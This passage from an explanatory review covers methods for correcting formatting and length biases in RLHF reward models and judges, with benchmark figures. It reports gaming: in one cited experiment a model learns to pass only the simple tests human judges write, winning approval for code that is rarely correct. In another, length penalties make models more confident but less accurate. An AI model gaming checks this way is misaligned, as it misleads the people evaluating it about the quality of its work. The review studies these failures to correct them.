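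### Deleting formatted answers, or scoring them separately

To stop a reward model from learning about formatting, Zhang and colleagues deleted answers with bold type or lists, which removed 57% of their training pairs. They compared the result with a method adapted from *ODIN* (2024), which was designed to separate an answer's quality from its length.

The reward model in this method gives each answer two scores, one for quality (q) and one for style (s). The sum of the two has to predict which answer the rater preferred:

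P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(qA + sA − qB − sB)))

Training also minimises a second quantity, calculated from the number of bold passages or list items in each answer:

|correlation of q with the count| − correlation of s with the count

This pushes q's correlation with formatting toward zero and s's as high as possible. Developers can then discard s and train the chatbot on q. The table shows how each version did on content-matched pairs and on four parts of the original RewardBench.

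| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted answers deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Both methods almost eliminated the preference for formatting. Deletion made the reward model less accurate in every category, probably because it had much less data to learn from. Separate scores caused almost no loss of accuracy and improved it on reasoning. They needed an adjustment for rare features, though. Fewer than 2% of answers contained bold type, so many batches had none, which made the correlation unstable. In an early version that targeted only bold type, accuracy on chat fell to 84.2%. Grouping the pairs that contained formatting solved the problem.

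The method assumes that quality and formatting are unrelated. If well-organised answers are better, forcing the correlation to zero removes some deserved credit along with the bias. Lambert regards style as central to what RLHF does for a model, so the correction could remove something users want. Zhang and colleagues used their corrected reward model to rank existing chatbots, but didn't train a new chatbot with it. *ODIN* did train chatbots, and reports a better balance between evaluation scores and length with two training algorithms. Tuning PPO's settings instead gave no clear recipe.

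*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model designed to separate useful features from spurious ones. On mathematics problems, the model's average reward barely changed with answer length. In another test, the researchers added a misleading opening phrase to the training data. A standard reward model's performance fell by 11.4 points, while the new model's fell by much less.

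### Balancing or adding pairs

A gentler form of filtering keeps some long answers but removes the advantage of length. Researchers delete comparisons until, for example, the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer as often as it is 20 tokens shorter. Singhal and colleagues got different results on three datasets. On Stack, the trained chatbot's answers shrank from 257 to 148 tokens, and simulated raters preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the data evidently helps only if the labels contain something besides length that the reward model can learn.

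Singhal and colleagues added training pairs, which avoids discarding data. Each pair combined an answer to the question with an answer to a different question, and the relevant answer was labelled as better. These pairs are not matched for content, but they train the reward model to give some long answers low scores. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to 0.35, with no loss of accuracy. The chatbot's answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and simulated raters scored them about as highly. On RLCD, however, the answers became longer and the simulated raters scored them lower.

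Content-matched pairs should correct a bias more precisely. The planted-bias experiment suggests this, because it shows how strongly a few hundred of them can affect a reward model. To remove a preference for lists, developers could add pairs in which a correct plain answer beats a wrong one in list form, as well as pairs in which the list deserves to win. However, pairs aimed at one feature may not help with another. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a version of the FsfairX reward model that other researchers had retrained on data meant to counter several biases, but not formatting bias. It favored bold type less than the original did (77.5% against 95.5%) but favored lists more (84% against 68.5%).

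### When one bias replaces another

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract points for length. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, this penalty often made training fail. In the one setting where training succeeded, answers were shorter than with standard PPO, but simulated raters chose them only 44% of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing long answers can make models less accurate but more confident. They subtracted up to eight points of reward for every 100 tokens, and trained four models at each strength of the penalty. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge didn't change. But the models' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while their accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Their confidence also became less reliable as a predictor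 of whether they were right.

The researchers attribute this to training shifting toward another feature that the reward model scored highly. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Such a strong penalty may also have harmed the answers directly by leaving less room to work them out. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

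They argue that this problem is built into the usual tests. A benchmark scores a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training produces new answers, which may exploit features that hardly matter in the old ones. They prove that four starting models can give identical benchmark results but respond to the same correction in four different ways. Quality improves cleanly in the first case, improves while a second bias grows in the second, doesn't improve in the third, and falls in the fourth. Even knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer wouldn't reveal which case applies. To find out, developers have to use the corrected reward model to select answers or train a model, then measure quality and several other features of the resulting answers.

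None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had enough evidence to pass this test. Five made quality worse in at least one setting. Another 12 improved a chatbot's answers, but their developers hadn't measured whether other biases grew. The remaining 13 had no such test of quality. The corrections may still have worked, but nobody has ruled out side effects.

Two of the five methods showed losses only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them using best-of-n selection. One adjusted scores for length and had seemed to work very well, cutting the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of answers. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had previously favoured longer ones. With one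 reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The other method, a correction that Fein and Lamparth had proposed earlier in 2026, still improved quality with four of the five reward models.

### Correcting the evaluation

A biased evaluation can hide the effects of a biased reward model, because both favour the same answers. The best-known remedy is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts a benchmark where chatbots could raise their scores by writing more. It uses a regression to predict the LLM judge's choice from the prompt, the chatbot and the difference in length between the two answers, then reports the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. Arena later applied a similar correction to human votes.

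According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this correction raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena voters also preferred longer answers, so the improvement suggests that length had influenced the LLM judge's choices considerably more than people's. The correction needs no new judgements, but it covers only length. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, length-corrected AlpacaEval scores tripled while the share of answers with bold type rose from 0.4% to 26.9%.

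### Rating one quality at a time

Raters who score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately may be less likely to let one influence the others. Wu and Aji found that separate scoring significantly improved the judgements of language models, especially on factual accuracy, but not those of crowdworkers. This seriously limits its use for correcting human labels. A separate question about accuracy can't help a rater who doesn't know the answer and doesn't look it up.

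For LLM judges, the gains depend on how developers use the criteria. *Judging the Judges* compared several methods by how often the judges agreed with human preferences on 400 pairs of answers. Asking for scores on five criteria did not significantly improve agreement by itself. Combining the criteria with step-by-step reasoning, and repeating each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This doubled the number of calls to the model, though each comparison with Gemini Flash cost only about a tenth of a cent. The paper again used human preferences as the standard, so it did not count errors that people and judges share.

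Reward models can score qualities separately too. Zhang and colleagues credit this design for ArmoRM's lack of a detectable preference for lists. But ArmoRM still strongly favoured bold type, so scoring qualities separately doesn't always prevent style bias. If bold type raises the score for every quality, averaging the scores won't remove the bias.

### Rewards that check the answer

For some questions, developers can replace the rater's opinion with a check, such as comparing a sum with the known result or running a program on test cases. Polish then raises the reward only if it helps the chatbot reach the right answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded checked correctness, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Training on a stand-in for human judgement had the opposite effect. A developer who relied on approval might therefore reject the better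 model, because people may like it no more than the old one.

In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, out of an average of 34 per problem, because the people judging the programs mostly wrote a few simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the easy tests and failed harder ones. People approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often than before training, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

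Many requests have no test like this. A developer can automatically check the date of a lunar eclipse, but not whether an explanation of the Moon's phases will make sense to a ten-year-old, or whether advice about a tenancy agreement is sound. For such requests, the reward has to come from a person's judgement or from a model trained to imitate it.
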